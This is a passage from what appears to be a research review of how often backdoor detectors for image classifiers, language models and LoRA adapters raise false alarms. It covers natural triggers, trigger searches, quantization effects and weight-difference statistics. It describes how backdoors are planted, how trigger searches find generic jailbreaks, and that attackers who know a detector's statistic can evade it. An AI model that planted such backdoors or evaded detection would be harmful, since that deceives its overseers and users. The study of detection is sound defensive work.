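Real stamp sizes all come from one network, so they are not independent, and they may not follow a Gaussian distribution. With only ten classes, the MAD is also an unreliable estimate of the spread. The table therefore shows a weakness in the rule but doesn't predict any particular model's false-alarm rate. Correcting the threshold, as in the third column, could make the rule miss real backdoors. The CIFAR-10 backdoor, with an index of 2.9, would still exceed the corrected threshold for ten classes, but a backdoor with the same index in a 43-class model would go undetected.

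An implementation that omits the factor 1.4826 effectively sets the threshold at 1.35 standard deviations. Under the same assumptions, it would flag 60% of clean ten-class models and 98% of clean 43-class models.

### Natural triggers

Some clean classes have unusually small stamps because the model contains a natural trojan, a shortcut that a clean model learns from its training data. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found a natural trigger, a small pattern that exploits such a shortcut, in a clean image classifier with many classes. When they placed a 25 × 25 pixel patch showing something like a junco's eyes and beak in the corner of hummingbird photographs, the model classified 78% of the photographs as juncos.

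This is almost unavoidable when classes are similar. Another of their clean models had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small central symbol. A search for a stamp that turns one sign into the other recovers that symbol. Neural Cleanse and ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) both flagged the model. ABS also reconstructs triggers, but it first stimulates individual neurons to narrow down the likely target classes.

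A natural trigger can be smaller and more general than a planted one. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 clean models from public sources, with at least one in every model. In VGG16, a standard image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class. The planted trigger shown for comparison covered 4.6%. In one clean sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

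An unusually small stamp is therefore weak evidence that someone planted a backdoor. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to what is in the training data, and to a lesser extent to the model's architecture and training procedure.

The two papers share several researchers but treat natural backdoors differently. Tao and colleagues regard them as vulnerabilities that a scanner should find, and they criticize existing scanners for finding at most 65 of the 315. Liu and colleagues call such a finding a false warning, because the model's creator isn't to blame for two birds looking alike. In an audit for tampering, a scanner that found more natural backdoors would raise more false alarms.

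The distinction also affects what a user should do next, because repairing a clean model after a false alarm may reduce accuracy more and enlarge the smallest working trigger less than repairing a backdoored one. Liu and colleagues tried to train the triggers out of five clean and five backdoored models. In the backdoored models, the average size of the smallest working trigger rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. In the clean models, the average size rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

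### Measured false alarms in image and text classifiers

Liu and colleagues built EX-RAY to filter out natural triggers that another scanner has found. Suppose the scanner finds a stamp that makes the network classify images of class V as class T. EX-RAY finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between ordinary V and T images, also swap the network's predictions. It then finds the corresponding set for V images with and without the stamp. If the two sets largely overlap, the stamp consists of features that normally distinguish V from T, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural.

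Most of their models came from TrojAI, a research programme that ran its detection competitions in numbered rounds (described by Reese and colleagues). The table shows how many models were flagged before and after filtering.

| Test | Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygon triggers | Neural Cleanse | 180 → 127 of 252 | 332 → 73 of 552 |
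| TrojAI round 2, polygon triggers | ABS | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygon triggers | ABS | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| ImageNet photographs, patch triggers | ABS | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |
| CIFAR-10, triggers mixing two objects | ABS | 5 → 5 of 5 | 20 → 4 of 20 |

Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the clean models in round 2, which had 5 to 25 classes. Under the Gaussian calculation, chance alone would account for at most 44%, so natural triggers probably explain part of the rest. Filtering reduced the false-alarm rate to 13%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 71% to 50%.

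The rates before filtering are high partly by design. Liu and colleagues let ABS accept large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors, which gave EX-RAY a hard test. In the most extreme case, the last row, ABS could use stamps of up to 600 pixels on images of only 1,024, and a stamp that covers more than half of an image can make a model classify almost anything as a dog. That all 20 clean models failed is due more to the size limit than to the models. A tight limit can miss real triggers, though, since the planted polygons in round 2 ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. With the limit at 3,200, ABS raised more than 400 false alarms on the 552 clean models.

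The number of clean images also matters. Round 4 supplied two to five per class instead of the earlier 10 to 20, and ABS flagged 70% of the clean models. It is much easier to find a stamp that makes a model misclassify three images than one that works on twenty, and many of the stamps ABS found probably worked only because there were so few images. A team that checks a model with a handful of images will likely have the same problem.

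EX-RAY's method also leads to errors. In one backdoored model, the two classes differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY classified the trigger as an ordinary class feature and the model as clean.

These results date from 2021, and the TrojAI teams later tuned their detectors. Reese and colleagues reviewed twelve rounds and, using each team's best submission, counted the clean models that no more than half of the teams classified correctly. These made up 4–14% of the clean models in nine rounds and 1–3% in the other three. Across all twelve rounds, they made up 126 of 1,730, or 7.3%.

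This figure shows that detectors built by different teams tend to fail on some of the same clean models, so agreement between several detectors is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it would be if their errors were independent. It isn't the false-alarm rate of any one detector, because a team could flag many clean models without affecting the count if the other teams judged them correctly. It also isn't specific to trigger searches, because the submissions included weight-based methods.

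In some rounds, the hard models had undergone stronger adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately disturbed inputs so that small disturbances don't change its answers. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the 36 hard models were trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings were not hard.

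Natural triggers alone may not explain how adversarial training affects false alarms. According to Liu and colleagues, the organisers introduced adversarial training in round 3 to push classes apart and suppress natural triggers, and ABS raised fewer false alarms there than in round 2 at the same size limit. Yet within some rounds, the clean models with the heaviest adversarial training were the ones detectors misjudged. Perhaps the training removes small natural triggers but also makes the models too different from those used to tune the detectors. Reese and colleagues leave the cause open.

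They also searched for natural triggers directly in the traffic-sign models of round 11. They optimised small patches, each covering 5–15% of a sign, to match the form of the planted triggers. Clean and backdoored models responded about equally to most patches, except for highly successful ones in backdoored models. In many of those cases, the search had rediscovered the planted backdoor. Where the starting class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches with a success rate above 80% made the model classify the sign as the attacker's chosen class.

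Reese and colleagues conclude that these models had real natural weaknesses, but milder ones than those that were planted. This finding is less alarming than the VGG16 result, perhaps because the round 11 models already had defences against adversarial inputs and the patches had to stay small and on the sign. It remains untested whether the clean models with the worst natural weaknesses are also the ones that detectors flag. They propose a way to measure that correlation but leave it for future work.

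Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, report a more recent rate for a method that uses a different signal. For each class, they train a small adapter that pushes the model towards that class, then measure the size of the resulting update and how well it aligns with the existing weights. A class with a planted shortcut should need only a small, well-aligned update. One version of the probe uses real images and the other uses images synthesised from the model itself. If both versions rank the same class as most suspicious, the method treats that class as a backdoor target and only then reconstructs a trigger to remove the backdoor.

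The two probes picked the same class for 12 of 48 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 25%. The rate was 41.7% for models with ten classes (10 of 24) and 8.3% for models with 43 or 100 classes (2 of 24). It was lower with more classes because the probes are less likely to pick the same class by accident when there are more to choose from. Multiple testing has the opposite effect in Neural Cleanse, where more classes mean more false alarms.

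Chance doesn't explain the whole rate, however. Two random picks would agree 10% of the time with ten classes and 1–2% with 43 or 100. The probes agreed at least four times as often, so they probably share a bias towards certain harmless classes. When Arazzi and Nocera added a reading from the network's final layer, the method named the right target class in 90.9% of backdoored models, up from 86.7%. But the share of held-out clean models that it confidently flagged rose from zero to about two-thirds. They attribute this rise to a bias towards a dominant class that both probes pick up.

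Backdoored models are easier to tell from clean ones when attackers poison more of the training data. With a fifth of the images poisoned, the probes agreed on 69.7% of 89 backdoored models, well above the 25% for clean ones. With 1% poisoned, they agreed on 46% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 41.7% of clean ten-class models, so a flag at that level is almost no evidence of a backdoor.

### Searching language models

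Because a language model has no short list of classes to test one by one, an auditor has to decide which behaviour would count as malicious and then search for text that produces it. Such text is often easy to find, even when nobody has planted a backdoor.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models to measure how well searches recover a planted trigger. When the trigger appears, some of the models stop refusing harmful requests, and others label dangerous messages as safe or adopt a hostile tone. The team also trained a clean control for each configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples.

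Their most successful search was also the simplest. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour, and in the top three in 17. Real auditors would do worse, because they can't be sure the trigger is on their list.

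A high rank was not always strong evidence that a string was a planted trigger. In a backdoored version of Qwen3-4B that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. For another Qwen3-4B model, the planted trigger ranked 345th, behind hundreds of unplanted strings.

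Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger. They converged on generic jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Well-aligned models can have jailbreaks too, so an auditor who treats any successful string as a trigger will flag clean models. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat a successful string as evidence that someone can elicit the behaviour, not as proof of a planted trigger.

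They do suggest that a model is anomalous and worth investigating if almost any string can jailbreak it. That is reasonable advice for deciding whether to deploy a model, but careless training could leave a model just as easy to jailbreak. Comparing the model with a matched clean control is more informative. In the models where the planted trigger stood out clearly, the control showed no comparable outlier. An outside auditor rarely has such a control, since building one requires the training data without the poison.

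Hughes and colleagues also tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by looking at the weights. Their statistic σ₁ measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the influence of the model's weights on a behaviour such as refusing. A planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ should fall. For a candidate string c they compute

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

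Discarding strings with ρ above 0.80 removed most successful decoys and kept nearly all planted triggers. The plotted candidates came from backdoored models, so the result shows that ρ can help find the right trigger in a compromised model, but not what share of clean models the test would flag.

Even a string that passes this test may not be the one the attacker chose. When Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on phrases referring to Joe Biden, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time. An auditor who found only "Barack Obama" would correctly conclude that the model has a backdoor but misidentify the trigger it was trained on.

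BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for the attacker's intended output rather than the trigger. It appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of unrelated, harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues every prompt the same way. In a backdoored model, the first word of the planted output may be enough to make the model produce the rest, whatever the prompt. BAIT scores each repeated continuation by the average probability the model gives to its tokens, and flags the model if the score passes a threshold.

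Computer code breaks the assumption that clean models give varied continuations. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a clean model that tends to list the names of the months after the token "month", regardless of the prompt. BAIT can mistake that list for a planted output. On several code models, its F1 score was close to zero. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of compromised models caught, so a low score can reflect false alarms, misses or both, and the false-alarm rate can't be calculated from it alone. BAIT does miss planted outputs, reconstructing them in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models even when Yan and colleagues supplied the correct first token.

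Their replacement, CodeScan, compares the structure of the generated code, so different variable names don't hide a repeated pattern. It then uses a language model to check whether the repeated code contains a particular security flaw. A list of months passes this check because it is harmless. On 117 models, CodeScan reached an average F1 of about 0.98. However, the security check helps only when the auditor can specify in advance what a harmful output looks like. CodeScan could also still flag a clean model that had learned an insecure pattern from public code.

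Fine-tuning could cause the same problem outside programming. If a company's support documents all contain the same greeting or legal notice, a model fine-tuned on them may complete that text after almost any prompt. BAIT could then flag this repeated, high-probability continuation even though it comes from an ordinary template.

### What quantization did to Neural Cleanse

Pandey and Ye trained one backdoored ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 and another on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They put a 3 × 3 white square in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images and changed those images' labels to class 0. They then ran five detectors on each model at 32, 8 and 4 bits. The detectors were Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, the detector version of Fine-Pruning, and STRIP, which blends an input with random clean images and treats unusually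 confident answers as a sign that a trigger is overriding the rest of the picture.

| Dataset | Precision | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Neural Cleanse | Other four detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Found | All missed |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed | All missed |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed | All missed |
| GTSRB | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Found | All missed |
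| GTSRB | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed | All missed |
| GTSRB | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Found | All missed |

Four of the five detectors that Pandey and Ye tested had already failed at full precision, so the experiment can't show what quantization does to those four. Their conclusion that 8-bit quantization defeats all five therefore rests on Neural Cleanse alone, which made two detections at full precision. It lost both at 8 bits and recovered one at 4 bits, in the only 4-bit model that still worked well. The 4-bit miss matters less in practice, because that model's accuracy had dropped from 90.8% to 52.7% and hardly anyone would deploy it.

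Pandey and Ye tested no clean models, so all of these errors are misses. They don't imply more false alarms, since a detector that no longer flags anything can't raise any.

The stamp sizes for CIFAR-10 show how the detections disappeared.

| Precision | Class 0 (backdoor target) | Class 1 | Class 2 | Median of all ten | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 215.6 | 296.5 | 275.9 | 282.1 | 15.4 |
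| 8-bit | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 0.0 |
| 4-bit | 222.9 | 284.9 | 189.5 | 246.1 | 33.9 |

At 4 bits, the target class needed a stamp of about the same size as before, but the sizes for the other classes spread out around it, so the target's anomaly index fell from 2.9 to about 0.5. Class 2, which has no backdoor, now had a smaller stamp than the target and an index of 1.1. A Neural Cleanse threshold low enough to catch the backdoor would also have flagged class 2.

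At 8 bits, the search ended with a stamp size of exactly 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye attribute this to the rounded weights, which they think turn the smooth surface that the search follows into flat steps. This explanation has a problem, because the search changes the stamp and not the weights, and rounding fixed weights doesn't make the output any less smooth as the picture changes. The 4-bit model had much coarser weights, and its classes still produced different sizes.

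Rounded activations are a more plausible cause. The 8-bit scheme rounded activations as the model ran, whereas the 4-bit scheme was a simulation that rounded only the weights and did all its calculations at 32 bits. Rounding an activation creates steps, because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The exact gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide the search.

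The software could have had the same effect. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's *quantize_dynamic* function for the 8-bit models. If the layers it creates pass no gradient back to the image, the first term of the search's sum has no influence and only the size penalty does. The penalty is the same for every class, so searches that begin with the same stamp would all end with the same stamp. That would explain why the ten sizes are identical and about an eighth of what the backdoor class needed at full precision.

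It would also mean that the recovered stamps don't work, since one stamp can't send the same picture to ten different classes. Pandey and Ye say the stamps satisfy the search's condition, which anyone with the models could check by stamping clean images and counting how often the model predicts each class. Knowing which layers the function converted would also help. ResNet-18 consists almost entirely of convolutions, and if those stayed at 32 bits, the "8-bit" model was barely quantized. Its unchanged accuracy is consistent with that, but also with ordinary 8-bit rounding, which changes weights by only a percent or two.

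The software explanation is a conjecture, but one could test it with little effort by simulating 8-bit weights in 32-bit arithmetic, as Pandey and Ye did for 4 bits, and running Neural Cleanse again. If Neural Cleanse finds both backdoors, the obstacle was the way the 8-bit model ran, and an auditor could avoid it by converting the weights back to 32-bit numbers before searching. If it still fails, rounding the weights does more damage than the 4-bit results suggest.

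A test on two backdoored models with one simple trigger is too narrow to show how quantization affects trigger searches in general. Pandey and Ye cite a 2024 evaluation by Ma and colleagues, which tested four defences on quantized models and also found worse performance.

### What compression and fine-tuning might do to a clean model

None of the studies above ran a trigger search on the same clean models before and after quantization, pruning or distillation, but their results support some predictions about false alarms.

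Moderate quantization probably leaves natural triggers in place. The planted backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time in both 8-bit models and in the 4-bit traffic-sign model. Natural triggers rely on features that the model uses for its normal task, so a quantized model that keeps its accuracy should keep most of these triggers. If the trigger search still works after quantization, it will probably flag the same clean models that it flagged at full precision.

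Quantization could also cause false alarms because of how the anomaly index is calculated. When all ten sizes are identical, the MAD is zero and the index is 0/0, which a program has to handle as a special case. If nine classes ended at 27.9 and one at 27.8, the MAD would still be zero and the odd class's index would be infinite. A program without a safeguard would then flag a clean model over a difference of 0.1. The published 8-bit run avoided this only because all ten sizes were the same.

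Neural Cleanse has an advantage here because it compares the size of each class's reconstructed trigger with the others in the same model. Enlarging or shrinking all the triggers by the same factor therefore doesn't change its anomaly index. ABS limits the trigger to a fixed number of pixels and BAIT uses a fixed probability threshold, so a compressed model can cross their limits even if all its classes or outputs shift together.

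Pruning is harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues pruned their backdoored language models to see whether the backdoors would disappear before the general skills did. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of the backdoor against refusals from 21% to about 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers cut it to about 7%. In both cases, the models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But when 90% of the model was removed and its knowledge score had fallen to the level of guessing, the measured success rate of backdoors that turn the tone hostile rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

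That increase may come from damage to the models as much as from the backdoors. A badly damaged model may produce text that an automatic judge labels as hostile, and a clean model pruned as heavily might do the same. Many strings would then appear to trigger the behaviour in a trigger search, as happened with the Qwen3-4B classifier. Measuring how often the behaviour appears without any candidate string would expose the problem.

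Distillation transfers a model's behaviour, so a student that imitates its teacher closely on ordinary images may well inherit the teacher's natural triggers. The student's own training data and smaller size could add others. The student's new weights don't in themselves prevent a trigger search, because the search doesn't need to compare them with the teacher's.

Fine-tuning is the change most likely to introduce new natural triggers, because it exposes the model to new data, and Tao and colleagues found that data composition was the main cause of these triggers. A company that retrains an image classifier to separate two nearly identical products would create the same situation as the two octagonal signs. The clean fine-tunes used as controls in *ToxScreen* come closest to a direct test. Where the planted trigger stood out in the backdoored model, the search found nothing comparable in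 its control. But those controls had extra training in refusing harmful requests or labelling them correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning on support documents wouldn't include that training.

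## How often does ordinary fine-tuning look like a backdoor in the weights?

Training a clean model at a different learning rate from the clean reference models can be enough to set off a detector based on weight differences. Two of Khilar's six clean fine-tunes caused false alarms, and both had been trained at a quarter of the rate used for the reference models. Rescaling every weight difference to the typical size for a clean fine-tune removed both false alarms.

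Weight-difference detectors condense millions of changed numbers into a few statistics, such as the overall size of the change, how far individual rows moved, how much of the change lies in a few directions, and how strongly it acts on each token. Ordinary training affects all of these. Measured false-alarm rates depend largely on how closely the clean models resemble the reference set.

### Scores for single tokens

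Khilar's detector reads the matrices through which the early layers take in a token. For every token k in the vocabulary, it takes x(k), the vector that represents the token at a given layer, and computes

σ(k) = the average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖ over the layer's input matrices,

where ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune. A large σ means that the two models' layers respond very differently to that token. Khilar obtains x(k) by running the trusted base model, so the suspect itself never has to run.

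These raw scores mostly reflect the base model, so Khilar converts them to the z-scores introduced earlier. In tests on three backdoored models, a trigger token ranked first by z-score in all three and by raw score in none. The method still identified a trigger token in six of six backdoored models when the clean reference models had been fine-tuned on a task unrelated to the suspect model's.

The method ranks some token first even in a clean model, so an auditor first has to decide whether there is a backdoor at all. To decide, Khilar takes the highest z-score over all tokens and early layers and compares it with the highest value from clean models kept out of the reference set. The two false alarms exceeded that threshold by 6% and 5%. Working backdoors in the same base model scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold, so raising it slightly would probably have removed both false alarms without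 missing any of those backdoors. The margin was smaller on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the weakest backdoor exceeded the threshold by 34% and the threshold came from a single clean model.

It may seem odd that gentler training raises the score. A likely explanation is that clean fine-tunes of one base model share part of their change. Suppose the first model's update is c + e₁ and the second's is c + e₂, where c is the shared part. Subtracting one from the other cancels c. If the first update is only a quarter as large, the subtraction gives

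¼(c + e₁) − (c + e₂) = −¾c + ¼e₁ − e₂.

Subtraction leaves three-quarters of the shared change, and the comparisons that defined "normal" contained none of it. Rescaling the updates to the same size before subtracting makes the shared change cancel again. Khilar gives a similar reason for ignoring layers that the suspect model's training didn't change. In those layers, subtraction leaves the reference model's entire update.

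Rescaling also lowered the score of a backdoored model trained at twice the usual learning rate, from 23 to 11 times the threshold. Without rescaling, part of a high score reflects the learning rate.

Even clean fine-tunes made with one recipe produce updates of different sizes. At individual layers, Khilar's clean updates ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 times the typical size on SmolLM2-360M, from 0.85 to 1.20 on GPT-2-medium, and from 0.60 to 1.27 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The z-scores varied more, with a clean model producing scores from 0.9 to 14.7 depending on the layer. The largest of 49,152 Gaussian scores would typically be about 4.1. Harmless training can therefore produce scores that would be practically impossible under a Gaussian distribution, so an auditor has to set the threshold using clean models rather than a statistics table.

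An attacker who knows which statistic an auditor uses can sometimes defeat it, so a low score doesn't clear a model.

### Outlying rows

A simpler test flags rows of a weight matrix that changed unusually much. Tanveer measures the length of each row of the weight difference, converts the lengths to z-scores and flags any row above 3. Tanveer also flags a weight difference if an unusual share of it lies in a few directions.

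Tanveer applied the rule to three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of them a harmless LoRA fine-tune. It flagged all three.

| Version | Largest row z-score | Matrices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor confined to three matrices | 20.43 | 3 |
| Backdoored LoRA fine-tune | 14.64 | 196 |
| Harmless LoRA fine-tune | 14.08 | 196 |

The two LoRA fine-tunes used the same adapter settings but different amounts of data. The harmless model trained on 1,299 examples and the backdoored one on 2,599, with three passes each, so the harmless model took about half as many steps. A larger update doesn't by itself change the z-scores, because multiplying the whole update by a constant leaves them the same, but longer training could still change how evenly the update is spread over the rows. With only one model of each kind, the comparison shows that harmless training can trigger the rule, but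 not how often.

A z-score threshold of 3 will almost certainly flag any fine-tune that changes every matrix. The 196 matrices contain about 770,000 rows. If the row lengths followed a Gaussian distribution, about 0.135% of them, or roughly 1,000 rows, would exceed the threshold by chance, and the largest z-score would be about 4.7. The harmless fine-tune reached 14.08, so even a threshold corrected for the number of rows would have flagged it.

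The rule gives the highest scores when changes are confined to very few rows. If only one of a matrix's n rows changes, its z-score is √(n − 1), however small the change. For Phi-2's vocabulary table, which has 51,200 rows, this gives 226.27, the exact maximum Tanveer reports for the backdoored Phi-2. A company could get the same score harmlessly by training one reserved token to mark the start of its own documents and leaving the rest of the table unchanged. Tanveer's full scanner doesn't give its strongest verdict on a weight anomaly alone, which is a sensible precaution given the harmless control.

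### Size and concentration in LoRA adapters

Two studies of LoRA adapters report perfect separation between clean and poisoned ones, but they get it from different statistics.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, read the four attention matrices of one late layer. For each matrix, they take the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the adapter's update and compute five numbers. Two measure size, namely σ₁ and the norm. Two measure concentration, namely the strongest direction's share

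E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ

and the entropy

H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, with πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσᵢ,

which is low when a few directions dominate. The fifth is the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when most entries are tiny and a few are large.

A logistic regression combines the resulting 20 numbers into one score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. The regressions made no errors on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per model.

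In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a single task, recognising prompt injections (text containing instructions meant to hijack a language model). On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the statistic that best separated poisoned from clean adapters was the variation in update size among an adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted for their dimensions. It was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones.

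The table shows how well individual statistics separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Statistic | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, three models | Lelle, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lelle, Qwen2.5-7B | Lelle, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
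| Size of the update | 0.57–0.61 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Variation in size among matrices | Not used | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Dominance of the strongest directions | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52–0.64 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Entropy | 0.75–0.82 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 0.79–0.98 | Not used | Not used | Not used |

Size was nearly useless in one study and almost perfect in the other. Lelle concludes that a backdoor does not show up as a few dominant directions. However, entropy, which also measures concentration, did fairly well on the 1.5B model and reached 0.92 when Lelle computed it on the feed-forward matrices alone.

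Differences in how varied the clean adapters were probably explain much of this disagreement. Lelle's four clean adapters differ only in their random seed, and their values lie within 3% of each other. The lowest poisoned value is just 1% above the highest clean one, a gap that is visible only because Lelle held everything else fixed. The clean adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from eight datasets, including school mathematics, computer code and film reviews. Such varied training should change the size of an update by far more than 1%, which would hide the effect of poisoning. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also measured only attention matrices. In Lelle's poisoned adapters, the updates to those matrices grew by only 0.4–1.4%, compared with 2–3% for the feed-forward matrices.

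A size threshold with a 1% margin is unlikely to keep working after an ordinary change in the training recipe. In Altaf's experiments, described earlier, longer training on Python code enlarged an update by 60%. Lelle kept every run at 200 steps, and a clean adapter trained somewhat longer would probably cross the threshold.

Such changes should affect concentration and kurtosis less, because multiplying the whole update by a constant changes neither. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not vary the learning rate or the length of training, and their combined score also includes the size measures. Harmless updates can also be concentrated, as Altaf's were after training on articles with shuffled words. Neither adapter study included clean training data that unusual, so their error-free results don't cover such data.

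The logistic regression may have learned partly from differences between datasets. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the clean adapters by dataset but the poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate, so the poisoned adapters could have come from a different mixture of datasets. All four datasets behind the clean test adapters were also used for clean adapters in the training set, so the test doesn't show how the detector treats a clean adapter for a new task.

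### A change of adapter rank

Lelle directly tested one ordinary setting, the adapter's rank, which limits how many directions its update can use. Values are in units of 10⁻⁴, and the threshold of 1.052 is the highest value among the four clean rank-16 adapters.

| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Flagged at 1.052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 0 of 3 clean, 0 of 3 poisoned |
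| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 0 of 4 clean, 30 of 30 poisoned |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 3 of 3 clean, 3 of 3 poisoned |

Doubling the rank made every clean adapter trigger a false alarm, and halving it let every poisoned one pass. Clean and poisoned adapters still separate within each rank, so an auditor can avoid the problem by setting a threshold for each rank. The rank is in the configuration file that normally comes with an adapter. However, three or four clean adapters are too few to set any of these thresholds precisely.

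Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also varied the rank, but they measured whether the two groups remained separable and did not test whether a detector fitted at one rank works at another. On a composite scale from 0 to 1, separability was 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32. The choice of layer mattered more, as separability was 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21.

The definitions of E and H suggest that a detector fitted at one rank would misjudge adapters of other ranks. If all r directions of an adapter are equally strong, E is 1/r and H is ln r. At rank 16 these are 0.06 and 2.77, and at rank 8 they are 0.13 and 2.08. A clean rank-8 adapter therefore looks more concentrated than a clean rank-16 adapter, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues associate greater concentration with poisoning. A detector fitted at rank 16 might flag the rank-8 adapter for that reason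 alone, though they did not test this.

### Why detection got worse at 7B

Khilar argues that weight-based detection degrades with scale, citing a fall in AUC from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The figures come from Lelle and cover one statistic, the variation in size among matrices, on two Qwen2.5 models. The test at 7 billion parameters used four clean and 19 poisoned adapters.

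At 7B, the random seed affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. Adapters trained with one seed ranged from 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ regardless of how many poisoned examples were in the training data, and those trained with another ranged from 6.23 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. Poisoning raised the average by about a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations at 1.5B. At a threshold that flagged no clean adapters, the best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried detected only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters.

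Part of the fall comes from counting adapters as poisoned when they had hardly learned the backdoor. In five of the 19, the trigger worked at most 15% of the time. But weak backdoors can't explain all of it. The three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had backdoors that worked 96% of the time on average, yet their values ran from 5.80 to 6.36, almost the same range as the clean adapters (5.78 to 6.32).

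Model size may not be the main cause either. On Llama-3.2-1B, which is smaller than either Qwen model, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, while the average size of the update perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. The results show that the useful statistic changes from one base model to another, but they are weaker evidence that detection becomes harder as models grow.

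In Lelle's 1.5B results, the flag is also ambiguous for the adapters trained on 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. All three exceeded the clean threshold, although the trigger worked no better in them than in a clean adapter. There was only one adapter at each count, but the statistic seems to have detected the poisoned data and not a working backdoor. The poisoned examples were prompt injections labelled as harmless, so a few honest labelling mistakes might have a similar effect. Khilar saw something similar in a Qwen model, where the trigger token still ranked first after further training on clean data had stopped the backdoor from working. In both cases, the flag correctly indicates tampering, but a team that then tests the model for a backdoor would find nothing and might wrongly record a false alarm.

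### Judging a change by what it was for

In Bulut's experiment, described earlier, a language model judged each fine-tune from a one-page summary of its weight change. Part of the summary lists the tokens that fine-tuning makes the last layer favour instead of those in a set of example answers. Each entry has an outlier score that compares it with 22 clean fine-tunes.

Outlier scores alone could not separate clean models from backdoored ones. When Bulut compared each clean reference model with the others, its top score fell between 5.8 and 14.2. In one backdoored model, the entry that exposed the backdoor scored 9.9, within that range. A script that used only the largest score, with a threshold set to avoid false alarms on earlier models, caught none of the 47 backdoored models. The revealing entry stood out because of its meaning, as training had made "invalid" more likely where a web address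 should end in "test".

A second script used some of this meaning by looking for unfamiliar words in web addresses. It caught 40 of the 47, as many as the language model did, but flagged 26 of the 320 clean updates (8.1%), compared with the language model's 2.2%. Over a wider set of tests, however, Bulut found no significant difference in accuracy between the script and the language model.

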